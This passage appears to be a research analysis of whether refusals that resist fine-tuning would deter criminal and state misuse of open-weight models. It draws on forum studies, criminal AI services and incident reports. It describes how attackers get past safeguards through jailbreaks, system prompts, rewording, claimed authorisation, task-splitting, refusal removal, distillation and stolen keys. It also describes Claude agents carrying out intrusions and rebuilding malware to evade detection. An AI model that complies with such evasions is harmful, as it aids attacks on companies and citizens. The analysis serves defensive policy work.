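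An attacker may not have to remove the safeguards from these models. UK AISI's testers met few refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the comparison, sometimes declined a task but complied when asked again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. A count of models labelled "uncensored" leaves out models like these, which are probably the more important substitutes.

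UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the hosted models. These estimates are based on the developers' advertised prices for using the models as a service. Someone who wants to avoid a provider has to find hardware to run the model.

### Kimi K3: a hardware barrier without a refusal barrier

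Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in late July 2026, is a good test of how much hardware matters. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the best American models at turning software flaws into working attacks, but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not block this work. CAISI explains that the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what a customer would get. CAISI calls the results preliminary.

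For cyberattacks, K3 has practically no refusals for an attacker to remove, but very few people can run it. Thunder Compute, which rents out processors, estimates that K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for serving K3 to customers. At the $3 an hour per processor assumed earlier, 64 would cost $192 an hour, and RAND's amateur would spend his $1,000 in about five hours. Twenty processors with 80 gigabytes each could hold the weights for a single patient user. The amateur could afford those for about 17 hours, if he knew how to connect them. A crime syndicate with $1 million could rent all 64 for seven months.

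The most resistant safeguard in the tampering experiments held for 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. If Moonshot had also given K3 refusals that hard to remove, an attack of that length would cost about $390 in computing under the earlier assumptions. The actual cost would be higher, because fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model and work spread over many processors is less efficient. Anyone who can afford to run K3 for a day could probably also afford the computing to remove its refusals, so the hardware needed for a model this large stops more people than the refusals would.

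Only the operator of a model needs the hardware, and one operator can serve many customers. Running 64 processors for a month would cost about $138,000, or $138 each for 1,000 subscribers. The most expensive plan at the role-play service that Lin and colleagues studied costs $99.99 a month, so $138 would be expensive but not implausible.

Several kinds of operator could host an unrestricted model. Ordinary cloud companies already host open-weight models, though they can monitor customers and close accounts. Some legal businesses sell access to uncensored models. 10a Labs describes one, Venice.ai, which commissioned a 24-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored products. An organized criminal group could rent processors under a false name or use stolen accounts, and a state program could use its own processors.

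Defenders are better off if an opportunist uses a hosted K3 than if the opportunist runs a stripped model on a laptop. A service that needs dozens of expensive processors has landlords, payment records and a large electricity bill, and the police can shut it down. None of this applies to a small model on a laptop. The need for expensive hardware therefore pushes opportunists towards suppliers that can be monitored, even if it does not stop them from getting help.

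Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models of the day within a year. If that still holds, a model as capable as K3 will run at home by about summer 2027. Refusals in K3 would matter more then than they do now, except that an attacker could use the smaller model instead.

### How long a protected model would have to stay ahead

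A refusal that resists fine-tuning matters only while the protected model is ahead of the unprotected ones, and a single open-weight developer's lead has recently been short. In Epoch's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model for 70 days from late January 2026, until GLM-5.1 passed it and led for 13 days. The score differences are small compared with the margins of error, but these periods suggest that a lead lasts weeks or a few months. In cyber ability, GLM-5.2 led for about six weeks before K3's weights came out.

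Some models are released when a more capable one is already available to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 140.8 in August 2025, when Alibaba had already published a model that scored 145.8. Durable refusals in gpt-oss would not have kept its level of general ability out of people's reach, though it did slightly better than a DeepSeek model in biology.

The lead would be longer if a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic released the weights of its best hosted model with durable refusals. At current lags, other open-weight models would then need roughly four to seven months to catch up. The lead could also last much longer if every leading developer adopted durable refusals at once, because unprotected models would then improve only when people stripped or retrained them.

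Existing unrestricted models are good enough for opportunists who want help with fraud, harassment or erotic role-play, and no lead by protected models would change that. The coding agent that solved RAND's hacking challenges in April 2026 used hosted models. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would reach that level between August and November 2026, earlier than the spring of 2027 suggested by the older estimate. An opportunist who wants to commit mass murder might keep trying for a year, like the most persistent novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. A protected model would have to stay ahead for that whole year to stop him. A two-month lead would only delay him, unless he lost interest or was caught in the meantime.

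An organized criminal group can pay to have a model's refusals removed. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how long the model stays ahead of the best alternative. Suppose a protected model would earn a group $50,000 a month more than that alternative. The group would pay up to $100,000 for a stripped copy if the lead lasted two months, and up to $300,000 if it lasted six. Refusals that resist fine-tuning would stop the group only if removing them cost more than that. At the costs measured so far, removal would be worthwhile even for a lead of a few days.

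Refusals that resist fine-tuning would not constrain a state program with its own specialists and processors, however long a lead the protected model might plausibly have over unrestricted ones. A program that preferred to wait rather than remove the protected model's refusals could run K3 or GLM-5.3 on its own machines.

Weights already released also limit what future refusals can achieve. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Criminals would keep that ability even if every developer adopted durable refusals tomorrow.

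How much this matters depends on the kind of attack. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix flaws in software, so a hacking model from 2026 should become less dangerous over time, unlike a model that can give a novice instructions for making a pathogen.

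## Studies of criminal forums and the AI services sold there

Criminal forums give some evidence of how many criminals download models without refusals and whether the models help them, because people there ask for tools, complain about the ones they have tried and advertise their own. Anyone can download such a model for free, but download counts don't show either of these things.

### What forum members do with AI

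*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the most thorough of these studies. It draws on CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. The archived forums are open to anyone and cover hacking, stolen accounts, romance scams and other ways to make money online. A keyword search found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and December 10, 2025. The keywords included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI.

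The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 600 at random and used an AI model to select the other 2,603, which seemed to be about "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to a model. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were needed because the AI-selected threads alone would have made vibe coding look far more common on the forums than it was.

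Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled forum members gained little from AI. Many asked for free access to "Dark AI", the researchers' term for chatbots that sellers advertise as having no refusals and often as trained on hacking material. But the researchers saw no significant evidence that novices had successfully used one to learn hacking or write a working tool. Novices could also manage without a model, because ready-made attack scripts circulate on the forums, some of them free. Many had also joined to be around other hackers, and wanted to learn from them rather than from a chatbot.

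Skilled members got more out of AI, but mostly used it as ordinary programmers do. They asked mainstream chatbots to explain errors and write routine code, and said that only someone who understood programming would notice the chatbots' mistakes. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better. A skilled criminal who breaks his project into ordinary programming tasks doesn't trigger refusals, so he has no reason to remove them.

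AI made the most difference to schemes that earn very little each time and depend on volume, such as social media bots, some romance scams, and websites filled with text just to earn advertising money. Refusals do little to stop these schemes either, because a request for a blog post or a flirtatious message looks innocent.

Forum members who wanted forbidden help had early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they became frustrated because working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many members said, however, that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than American ones. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where an old jailbreak keeps working because no provider can update the model. They found these models slower and much less useful, and needed powerful hardware to run them.

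These people were jailbreaking the offline models rather than fine-tuning them. Refusals that resist fine-tuning would not have stopped them unless the training that produced those refusals also made the models harder to jailbreak.

A study of a single forum suggests that AI plays a small part in most fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum that resembles Reddit, between February 2018 and January 2026. Only 1,102 of these posts and comments, or 0.30%, mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The community for exploiting banks had three mentions, and the one for laundering the proceeds had five. WormGPT and similar criminal chatbots came up 109 times, compared with 375 for ChatGPT.

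The search terms did not include DeepSeek or the word "uncensored", so the true numbers must be higher. People can also use a model every day without mentioning it. But if fraudsters mainly struggle to get money out of banks and launder it, whether a model helps them write code or emails or refuses will make little difference to how much they steal.

### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to July 10, 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. If they collected the later threads in the same way, about four times as many AI-related threads appeared per month in 2026 as before.

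From January, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers were doing. They used it mostly for the ordinary software an illegal business needs. Newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to produce anything useful, and more people complained about AI-written projects that had become impossible to maintain. Many announced a finished program and then found they could not make money from it. Jailbreaks still worked but had become more elaborate, and scammers sold fake access to Claude.

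Many more people were using AI, but the researchers still found that only skilled users used it effectively. This is hard to reconcile with the agent that solved RAND's hacking challenges from simple prompts in April 2026. Part of the explanation may be that RAND's targets were undefended and the agent did not have to turn a successful attack into money. New methods also take time to spread. The sample ended about two weeks before Kimi K3's weights came out, so it doesn't cover what criminals have done since then with the strongest open-weight models.

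### The services on sale

An opportunist who cannot get a jailbreak to work can pay somebody who has one. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. WormGPT accounted for 26% of the product mentions in that study and FraudGPT for 18%, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Many of the products resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak added. Buyers complained about quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed, and many services did not last long.

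The first WormGPT appeared in 2023 and used an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. It closed soon after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator, but other sellers kept using the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later versions that the security company Cato Networks examined. One ran on xAI's hosted model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Both got past refusals with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the operator gives the model before the customer types anything. Such services typically cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and some sellers offered a private installation for €5,000.

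Hughes and colleagues quote a post by people who claimed to have made a well-known criminal chatbot. The posters said that it ran on GPT-J, a small public model, and that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

Xanthorox, which its developer began advertising on dark-web forums in February 2025, seemed more ambitious. The developer claimed to run his own models on his own servers, and charged $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with custom fine-tuning and round-the-clock support. He also ran a website and a YouTube channel. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* suggests the real danger may be how easily anyone can build and sell such a system.

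Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The service wrote good code for two malicious programming tasks, but could not search the internet and knew nothing about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. They also got it to reveal its system prompt, which told it to disregard moral constraints, a jailbreak that a seller with his own unrestricted model would not need. When they asked what model it was, it named Google's Gemini Pro.

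A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in violation of the company's rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the service ran on several commercial products, and that Google had disabled all the Xanthorox accounts it identified.

Sancho and colleagues think that criminals choose hosted models because the models they could run themselves are worse. Stolen access may be another reason. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model and bill the key owner's account. A seller with a stolen key therefore doesn't pay for the computing, while one who runs an open-weight model usually has to pay for hardware.

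Refusals that resist fine-tuning would affect only some of these sellers.

| Service | Underlying model | How the seller avoids refusals | Would durable refusals in open-weight models raise the seller's costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First WormGPT | Open-weight, from EleutherAI | Uses a model without such safeguards | Not while older unprotected models are good enough |
| WormGPT version on Grok | Hosted | System prompt | No |
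| WormGPT version on Mixtral | Open-weight | System prompt | Only if the training also hindered jailbreaks |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and other commercial products | System prompt and apparently fine-tuning | No |
| Fine-tuned models in BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) | Open-weight | Fine-tuning | Yes |

### Why the counts disagree

The effect durable refusals could have depends on how many sellers belong in the last row, and security companies disagree about that. According to *Threat Zone 2026*, the Russian company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels. About 77% of the posts concerned jailbreaks of public models and 22% concerned uncensored models. Of the uncensored models on offer, about 30% were public models with a built-in jailbreak prompt, and 70% were open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious material. Some were free and others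 cost between $6 and $990 a month.

Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, describe a very different market at the end of 2025, dominated by services based on jailbroken commercial models. They report finding no genuinely home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. A fine-tuned copy of a public model is not home-grown, so it could count towards the 70% without contradicting Trend Micro's finding. Some products are also hard to classify. Ciancaglini and Sancho say the free tool KawaiiGPT relies on the commercial services DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2. But DeepSeek and Kimi K2 are also available as open weights, so another analyst might call the tool open-source.

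The companies also counted different things. Trend Micro concentrated on services that criminals sell, while BI.ZONE included free models. There are thousands of free stripped models that forum members could recommend to one another. A list of models also does not show how many people use each one, and one popular service based on Gemini could have more customers than 50 obscure fine-tuned models combined.

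Sellers also lie about their products. Xanthorox, for example, was falsely advertised as self-hosted. BI.ZONE tested the ability of the most popular uncensored models to write attack tools, but it does not explain how it identified the model behind each product.

The market may also have changed between the two reports. Production of stripped models jumped after the single-command tool appeared in late 2025. Trend Micro's description ends at about that time, and BI.ZONE published its figures the following June. Language is a less likely explanation for the difference between the reports, because Google Threat Intelligence Group also covered Russian-language forums and found criminals struggling to build custom models.

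Each company has something to gain from its findings. Trend Micro sells a filter that helps model providers detect malicious requests, which is most useful if criminals depend on those providers. BI.ZONE ends its announcement by promoting an AI product for defenders. Google can present closing accounts as a success, but it also had to admit that criminals were using Gemini, and it has the account records to know. Those records cover only sellers who use Google's models, so they would not include a seller who ran a stripped model on rented processors.

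Dupont and colleagues criticize the security industry for exaggerating threats to sell products, although they got their own data from a security company that employs one of them. Findings that go against a company's interest deserve the most trust. For example, BI.ZONE would benefit from alarm, but it reports that none of the popular uncensored models it tested could produce a finished attack tool or make up for a novice's lack of expertise.

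These studies suggest that jailbroken hosted models supplied most of the paid market until the end of 2025, and that fine-tuned open-weight models supplied a smaller share, which may have grown since. Refusals that resist fine-tuning would not have affected most of that market. Such refusals would matter more if providers of hosted models became better at closing criminals' accounts, because sellers would then have to run open-weight models themselves.

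### What a seller would charge

A buyer of one of these services does not have to know how to fine-tune a model, because the seller has already done the work. Durable refusals would affect the buyer only by raising the seller's costs. If removing the refusals costs F dollars and the seller has N customers who each stay for M months, he has to add

F / (N × M)

to the monthly price to recover the cost. The table compares a small seller with 20 customers for three months and a large one with 500 customers for a year. The costs of removal come from the earlier examples, except for the last.

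| Cost of removing the refusals | Added to the small seller's monthly price | Added to the large seller's monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| $26 (computing only) | $0.43 | Less than $0.01 |
| $3,026 (with an engineer's time) | $50 | $0.50 |
| $20,000 | $333 | $3.33 |
| $1 million | $16,667 | $167 |

If removing the refusals cost $20,000, the small seller would have to more than double Xanthorox's price of $300 a month, while the large seller would barely have to raise it. RAND's amateur, with $1,000 to spend, could afford three months of Xanthorox at the current price or the large seller's new one. If removal cost $1 million, he could still afford two months from the large seller.

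Durable refusals would therefore hurt small, short-lived sellers most. Such sellers have run many criminal AI services, but Ciancaglini and Sancho report that a few established sellers now dominate. Hughes and colleagues cite *Malla*, a 2024 study that found 212 criminal AI services running on eight underlying systems. If one supplier removes a model's refusals for dozens of resellers, the resellers can split the cost and their customers will pay very little extra. But the police would then have fewer suppliers to look for.

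The seller can raise his price only so far before his customers go elsewhere. Suppose a protected model is worth $100 a month more to a customer than the best free alternative. The small seller could not add $333 to his price, so he would not remove the model's refusals. If the model were worth only $2 more, the large seller could not recover his costs either. As with the other routes, refusals that are hard to remove deter the most sellers when the protected model is only slightly better than unprotected ones, which is also when deterring them prevents the least harm.

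Mistrust between criminals could make durable refusals somewhat more effective than the table suggests. A seller has to pay to remove the refusals before he has any customers, and he may find it hard to prove that he has really removed them. A competitor can make the same claim while reselling a jailbroken Gemini for less. Few people would invest $20,000 in those conditions, though an established seller with a good reputation might.

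Sellers can also hire people with skills they lack. BI.ZONE found advertisements for specialists to fine-tune uncensored models on malware code and detailed attack descriptions. These sellers wanted to make the models more capable, not to remove their refusals. The advertisements suggest that some sellers cannot do this work themselves but expect to find someone who can.

### Whether modest friction is enough

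The frustration on the forums can also be read more hopefully, as a sign that even a small obstacle could stop many would-be attackers. If people give up because jailbreaks keep failing after a week, many of them must have little patience. The constant requests for free access also suggest that many will not pay anything. Refusals that cost $50 to remove would stop those people as well as refusals that cost $20,000 to remove, as long as nobody gives away a copy of the model with the refusals already removed.

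Hughes and colleagues share some of this optimism, concluding that safeguards make large-scale criminal use of AI harder even when people can get around them fairly easily. Their best example is fake nude images of real women. In 2023, a forum member was selling these for $1 each, or $75 for 90. In early 2026, Grok's image generator let any X user make them with few restrictions, and the abuse led to calls to ban the platform. They infer that safeguards had previously kept untrained users from making these images in large numbers.

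The comparison is imperfect because Grok removed more than a refusal. Users also no longer had to find or pay a seller, and they could share the results on the social network that the tool was part of. Still, the comparison suggests that a small obstacle can prevent real harm when many casual users could each do some damage.

The evidence is much weaker for hacking. Forum members who could not get a model to help still had ready-made scripts, so they may have turned to those and carried on with the crime. People who stopped trying may also have stopped posting, and nobody knows how many there were.

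Most of the frustration also involved hosted models, whose providers kept blocking new jailbreaks. With an open-weight model, somebody has to get past the refusals only once. Forum members disliked the offline models because they were slow and weak, not because they refused too often. As models that run at home improve, these drawbacks will shrink, and refusals that resist both fine-tuning and jailbreaks could then deter some of the people whom poor quality deters now. But Hughes and colleagues also say that safeguards cannot deter motivated attackers.

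Prices could help measure how much friction refusals create. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking what sellers charge for fake nude images as a measure of how well safeguards work. If a developer released a model with durable refusals, researchers could similarly compare the price of access to a version with the refusals removed against the price of access to an equally capable unprotected model. A lasting difference would mean that the refusals were costing sellers money. If sellers offered both at the same price within a few days, the refusals would have little effect on their customers.

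### People who do not post

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join and exclude serious organized crime groups and governments from their conclusions. Dupont and colleagues also included forums such as Exploit and XSS, which admit members only by invitation or after strict checks. They too found doubts about AI's effectiveness and worries about whether it was safe to use, but they studied only 163 conversations, a small sample of such a varied population.

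The posts also come disproportionately from a small number of users. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 8.8% of the users on Dread had written 48.4% of the material, while most of the others posted briefly and did not return. None of these studies capture customers who subscribe to a criminal chatbot and never discuss it.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI tools were transforming hacking, people would be selling tools, guides and services based on them. This is a good argument about anything that earns more when sold than when kept secret. But a ransomware group with an unusually good model stripped of its refusals might earn far more by using it than by selling it. Such a group would have good reason to keep the model secret, and a state program has no reason to advertise one.

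None of these studies looked for people who want to build biological or chemical weapons, and such people would have little reason to discuss their plans on a fraud forum. The finding that novices gain little from AI therefore applies to hacking and fraud, but not to a lone attacker who has strong intent and doesn't know how to fine-tune a model. Durable refusals might be most useful against that kind of attacker.

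## Incident reports on organized criminals and state programs

Organized criminals and government hackers have little reason to discuss their methods on open forums, but investigators can study the traces their attacks leave. AI providers and security companies published the cases below between November 2025 and September 2026. In most of them, the attackers used hosted models, even though those models sometimes refused their requests and the providers could close their accounts. Durable refusals in open-weight models would not have hindered those attacks.

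### A novice who broke into fourteen companies

One of the best-documented intruders had little skill. He had copied two AI coding agents onto someone else's server, and the server's owner found them and gave the intruder's files to the security researchers at OALABS. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and occasionally with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex. The files record break-ins at at least 14 companies.

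The logs contain only ten refusals on policy grounds, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The attacker presented his requests as part of an authorized security test, and when a model refused he usually got past it by rewording the request. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most of the refusals came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got a list of strategies that included extortion and selling the data, but nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

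His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", and he once asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name. He was an opportunist rather than an organized criminal. The agent did most of the technical work, as in RAND's April 2026 test, but the targets were real companies. The case weakens the finding from the forums that only skilled people use AI effectively for hacking. But he may have had the same trouble making money as many forum members.

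He did not need an open-weight model because he stole access to a hosted one. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer, and his files included other stolen copies. OALABS Research suggests that a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably have done the same work. This judgement is not based on a test, but it is consistent with UK AISI's finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking tasks.

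### Criminals with more skill

Skilled criminals have used hosted models to do far more damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They already had a working business before they started using Claude. One had built a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside by mistake.

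Claude let the operators attack systems they did not understand in detail. They set a general goal and left the agent to examine the victim's network, write programs and try again when something failed. Any refusals they met did not prevent the attacks. The operators took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

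These operators also stole API keys from their victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic points out that a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make his activity look like the owner's. A model stripped of its refusals and run on rented processors has none of these advantages, so even a criminal who could easily fine-tune a model may prefer a stolen key.

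Of the criminal cases, investigators know least about the model used in one involving a zero-day exploit, which attacks a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit it had found in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped develop. Prominent cybercriminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit let someone with a valid username and password bypass the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack, and no damage has been confirmed.

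Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score in the code. They do not believe the attackers used Gemini, but they have not identified the model. It could have been another company's hosted model, or an open-weight model with its refusals intact or removed. Nobody outside the group knows whether the model refused any requests, or whether the attackers could have found the flaw without it.

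Criminals' prior skill seems to greatly affect what they achieve with AI. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompt logs and other files that attackers had left exposed. Novices built malicious tools that worked but could not easily repair or improve them, while advanced users built highly effective attack platforms. One operator who understood little about programming got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model started to object once it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but by then he had the basic tool.

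Cisco Talos also found that most attackers got past refusals without a sophisticated jailbreak. They claimed to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition, or they split the work into harmless-looking pieces.

### State groups on hosted models

Government hackers have used the same products. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The attackers built a system in which Claude surveyed the targets, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected usernames and passwords. Claude then extracted data with little human supervision, sorted it by its value to an intelligence service and wrote up the attack for the operators.

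By September 2026, Anthropic had found this way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals, and publicly downloadable software reproduced much of the system. The state's head start in using AI agents therefore seems to have lasted less than a year, so what state programs do now may not stay beyond everyone else's reach.

A skilled team ran the Russian operation in Anthropic's report and used Claude to automate most of the work. Its methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and it had its own malware, phishing platform and tools for taking over phones. When security software began detecting one of its programs, AI agents modified and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. The team targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two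 makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

Google's findings cover groups from all four countries that Western governments most often accuse of hacking. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the Iranian group APT42 had used Gemini to invent convincing reasons for contacting its targets and to develop malware. The North Korean group UNC2970, whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used it to research defence companies, job roles and salaries. Chinese groups used Gemini to analyse software flaws, plan tests of American targets and fix their own code.

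By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that attacks on them worked. It also found that suspected Russian groups had targeted Ukrainian organizations with malware containing large amounts of harmless code, written by a language model and meant to disguise the malware's purpose. Google did not say which model wrote the code. Its evidence about Russia therefore comes partly from finished malware, while its evidence about the other three countries comes mostly from their use of Gemini.

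Refusals hindered these groups somewhat but did not drive them away. A Chinese group that Google calls UNC795 used Gemini several days a week. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules, but the group kept returning for help with coding and research. Google then disabled its accounts.

Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker who built phishing pages and spying software, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the work into smaller tasks. In another case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report for a user linked to Chinese police, then produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" after the user rephrased the request.

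A refusal that resists fine-tuning would have the same weakness, because it too applies only to requests that the model recognizes as harmful.

### Attacks that leave no record with a provider

These cases may understate how often capable attackers use open-weight models. Google and Anthropic can see what people do with their own models, but they have no account to inspect when someone runs a model stripped of its refusals on private hardware. Investigators might find the attacker's malware or victims without learning which model he used, as happened with the zero-day exploit.

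An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose attackers carry out 100 operations with AI, 60 with hosted models and 40 with local models run on their own machines. If investigators identify the model in 30% of the hosted cases and 2% of the local ones, they will know of 18 hosted cases and about one local case. Hosted models would then account for about 96% of known cases but only 60% of all cases. Even if 80 of the 100 operations used local models, hosted models would make up about 79% of known cases.

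| Operations with hosted models | Operations with private models | Known hosted cases | Known private cases | Hosted share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 18 | 0.8 | 96% |
| 20 | 80 | 6 | 1.6 | 79% |

Files recovered from attackers avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on a provider's records. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says the Cisco Talos study showed hackers of all skill levels working mostly with closed models. But Cisco's researchers studied the logs that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a computer, and people use those programs mainly with hosted models. Careless attackers are also more likely to leave their files where others can find them, as the OALABS intruder did by keeping his on a stranger's server.

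In the same logs, Cisco Talos did see an attacker abandon a model that refused a task and switch to an uncensored one, which completed it. This is direct evidence of displacement, and it suggests that switching took him little effort. It does not establish that he went on to attack anyone successfully, and none of the other cases here is a confirmed break-in using an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

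Two state-linked projects used models running on their own equipment. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the country's intelligence service, used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used local models to write reports on people, so when Anthropic closed his account, it stopped his development work but not the surveillance. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for choosing military targets and connected the software to a model on an internal network.

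Anthropic learned about both local models only because their users also had Claude accounts. A program that used only local models would not have appeared in Anthropic's report. There is no sign that either user had to remove refusals from the local model. A model may not refuse to summarize phone records or run military software, especially if its developer never trained it to refuse surveillance tasks.

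The choice of which cases to publish also introduces bias. Anthropic describes the cases in its report as the most notable and novel activity it had identified, not typical misuse. The report therefore cannot show what share of state hackers use Claude, how often refusals stop them, or how many gave up after a first attempt.

### What each state could do instead

The main alternatives for a state that lost access to hosted models would be to fine-tune an open-weight model, train its own, copy a hosted model by training on its answers, or steal a model's weights. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea differ in their ability to use these methods, and the incident reports document only some of the methods.

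| Country | What the reports document | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| China | State-linked groups used Gemini and Claude; a defence researcher ran a local model; companies trained leading models and, according to Anthropic, copied Claude's abilities | Fine-tuning or training models specifically for intelligence or weapons work; stealing weights |
| Russia | A state-linked group used Claude for espionage; suspected state-linked malware contained AI-written code; freelancers built drone software around a small language model | Removing refusals from a large model; training or copying a leading one; stealing weights |
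| Iran | State-linked groups used Gemini for phishing and Claude for surveillance software and malware | Removing refusals from a large model; copying narrower skills from a hosted one; stealing weights |
| North Korea | State-linked groups used Gemini to research targets and software flaws | Removing refusals from a large model; copying narrower skills from a hosted one; stealing weights |

All four states could probably fine-tune a model instead, which is what durable refusals are meant to obstruct. The computing is cheap for a government, even with a very large model, and each state needs only a few people who know how to train one. Given the programming skill of their hackers, all four could very likely find such people. This is a judgement about their ability and isn't based on documented use.

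Training a leading model is much harder. Chinese companies have done it, and a Chinese state program could use their models without removing a foreign developer's refusals. The incidents do not show whether Russia, Iran or North Korea could train anything comparable. These states could also run Chinese models, but they would depend on what Chinese developers chose to release.

In distillation, someone sends a hosted "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model to imitate its answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and it is an ordinary technique when the teacher's owner permits it. Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies did it without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and another 23 million to Moonshot.

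These were companies, not state programs, and they apparently wanted to improve commercial products. Anthropic competes with them, and outsiders cannot check how it attributed the traffic. Google's earlier evidence also points to private actors. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that companies and researchers around the world frequently tried to copy Gemini. One attempt used more than 100,000 prompts.

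Distillation matters for durable refusals because the teacher's safeguards do not automatically carry over to the student. Anthropic also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The student can be any open-weight model, including one with weak refusals. If a new model with durable refusals were better than the rest, a state could use that model's harmless answers to improve an unprotected one. The state would probably gain less capability this way than by removing the refusals, but it would not have to break them.

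Smaller states might copy only the skills they need. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. These states would still need a supply of accounts that the provider does not recognize as connected, and people who can train the student model. Iran's known surveillance units had 16 Claude accounts in total, while Alibaba's campaign had more than 3,500 at its peak.

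Stealing the weights of a hosted model would avoid the cost of training, but there is little evidence that anyone has tried. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state groups it tracked in 2025. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in the hope of using an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, he tried more than a dozen ways of getting access, and all of them failed. There is no sign that he was trying to take the model's weights.

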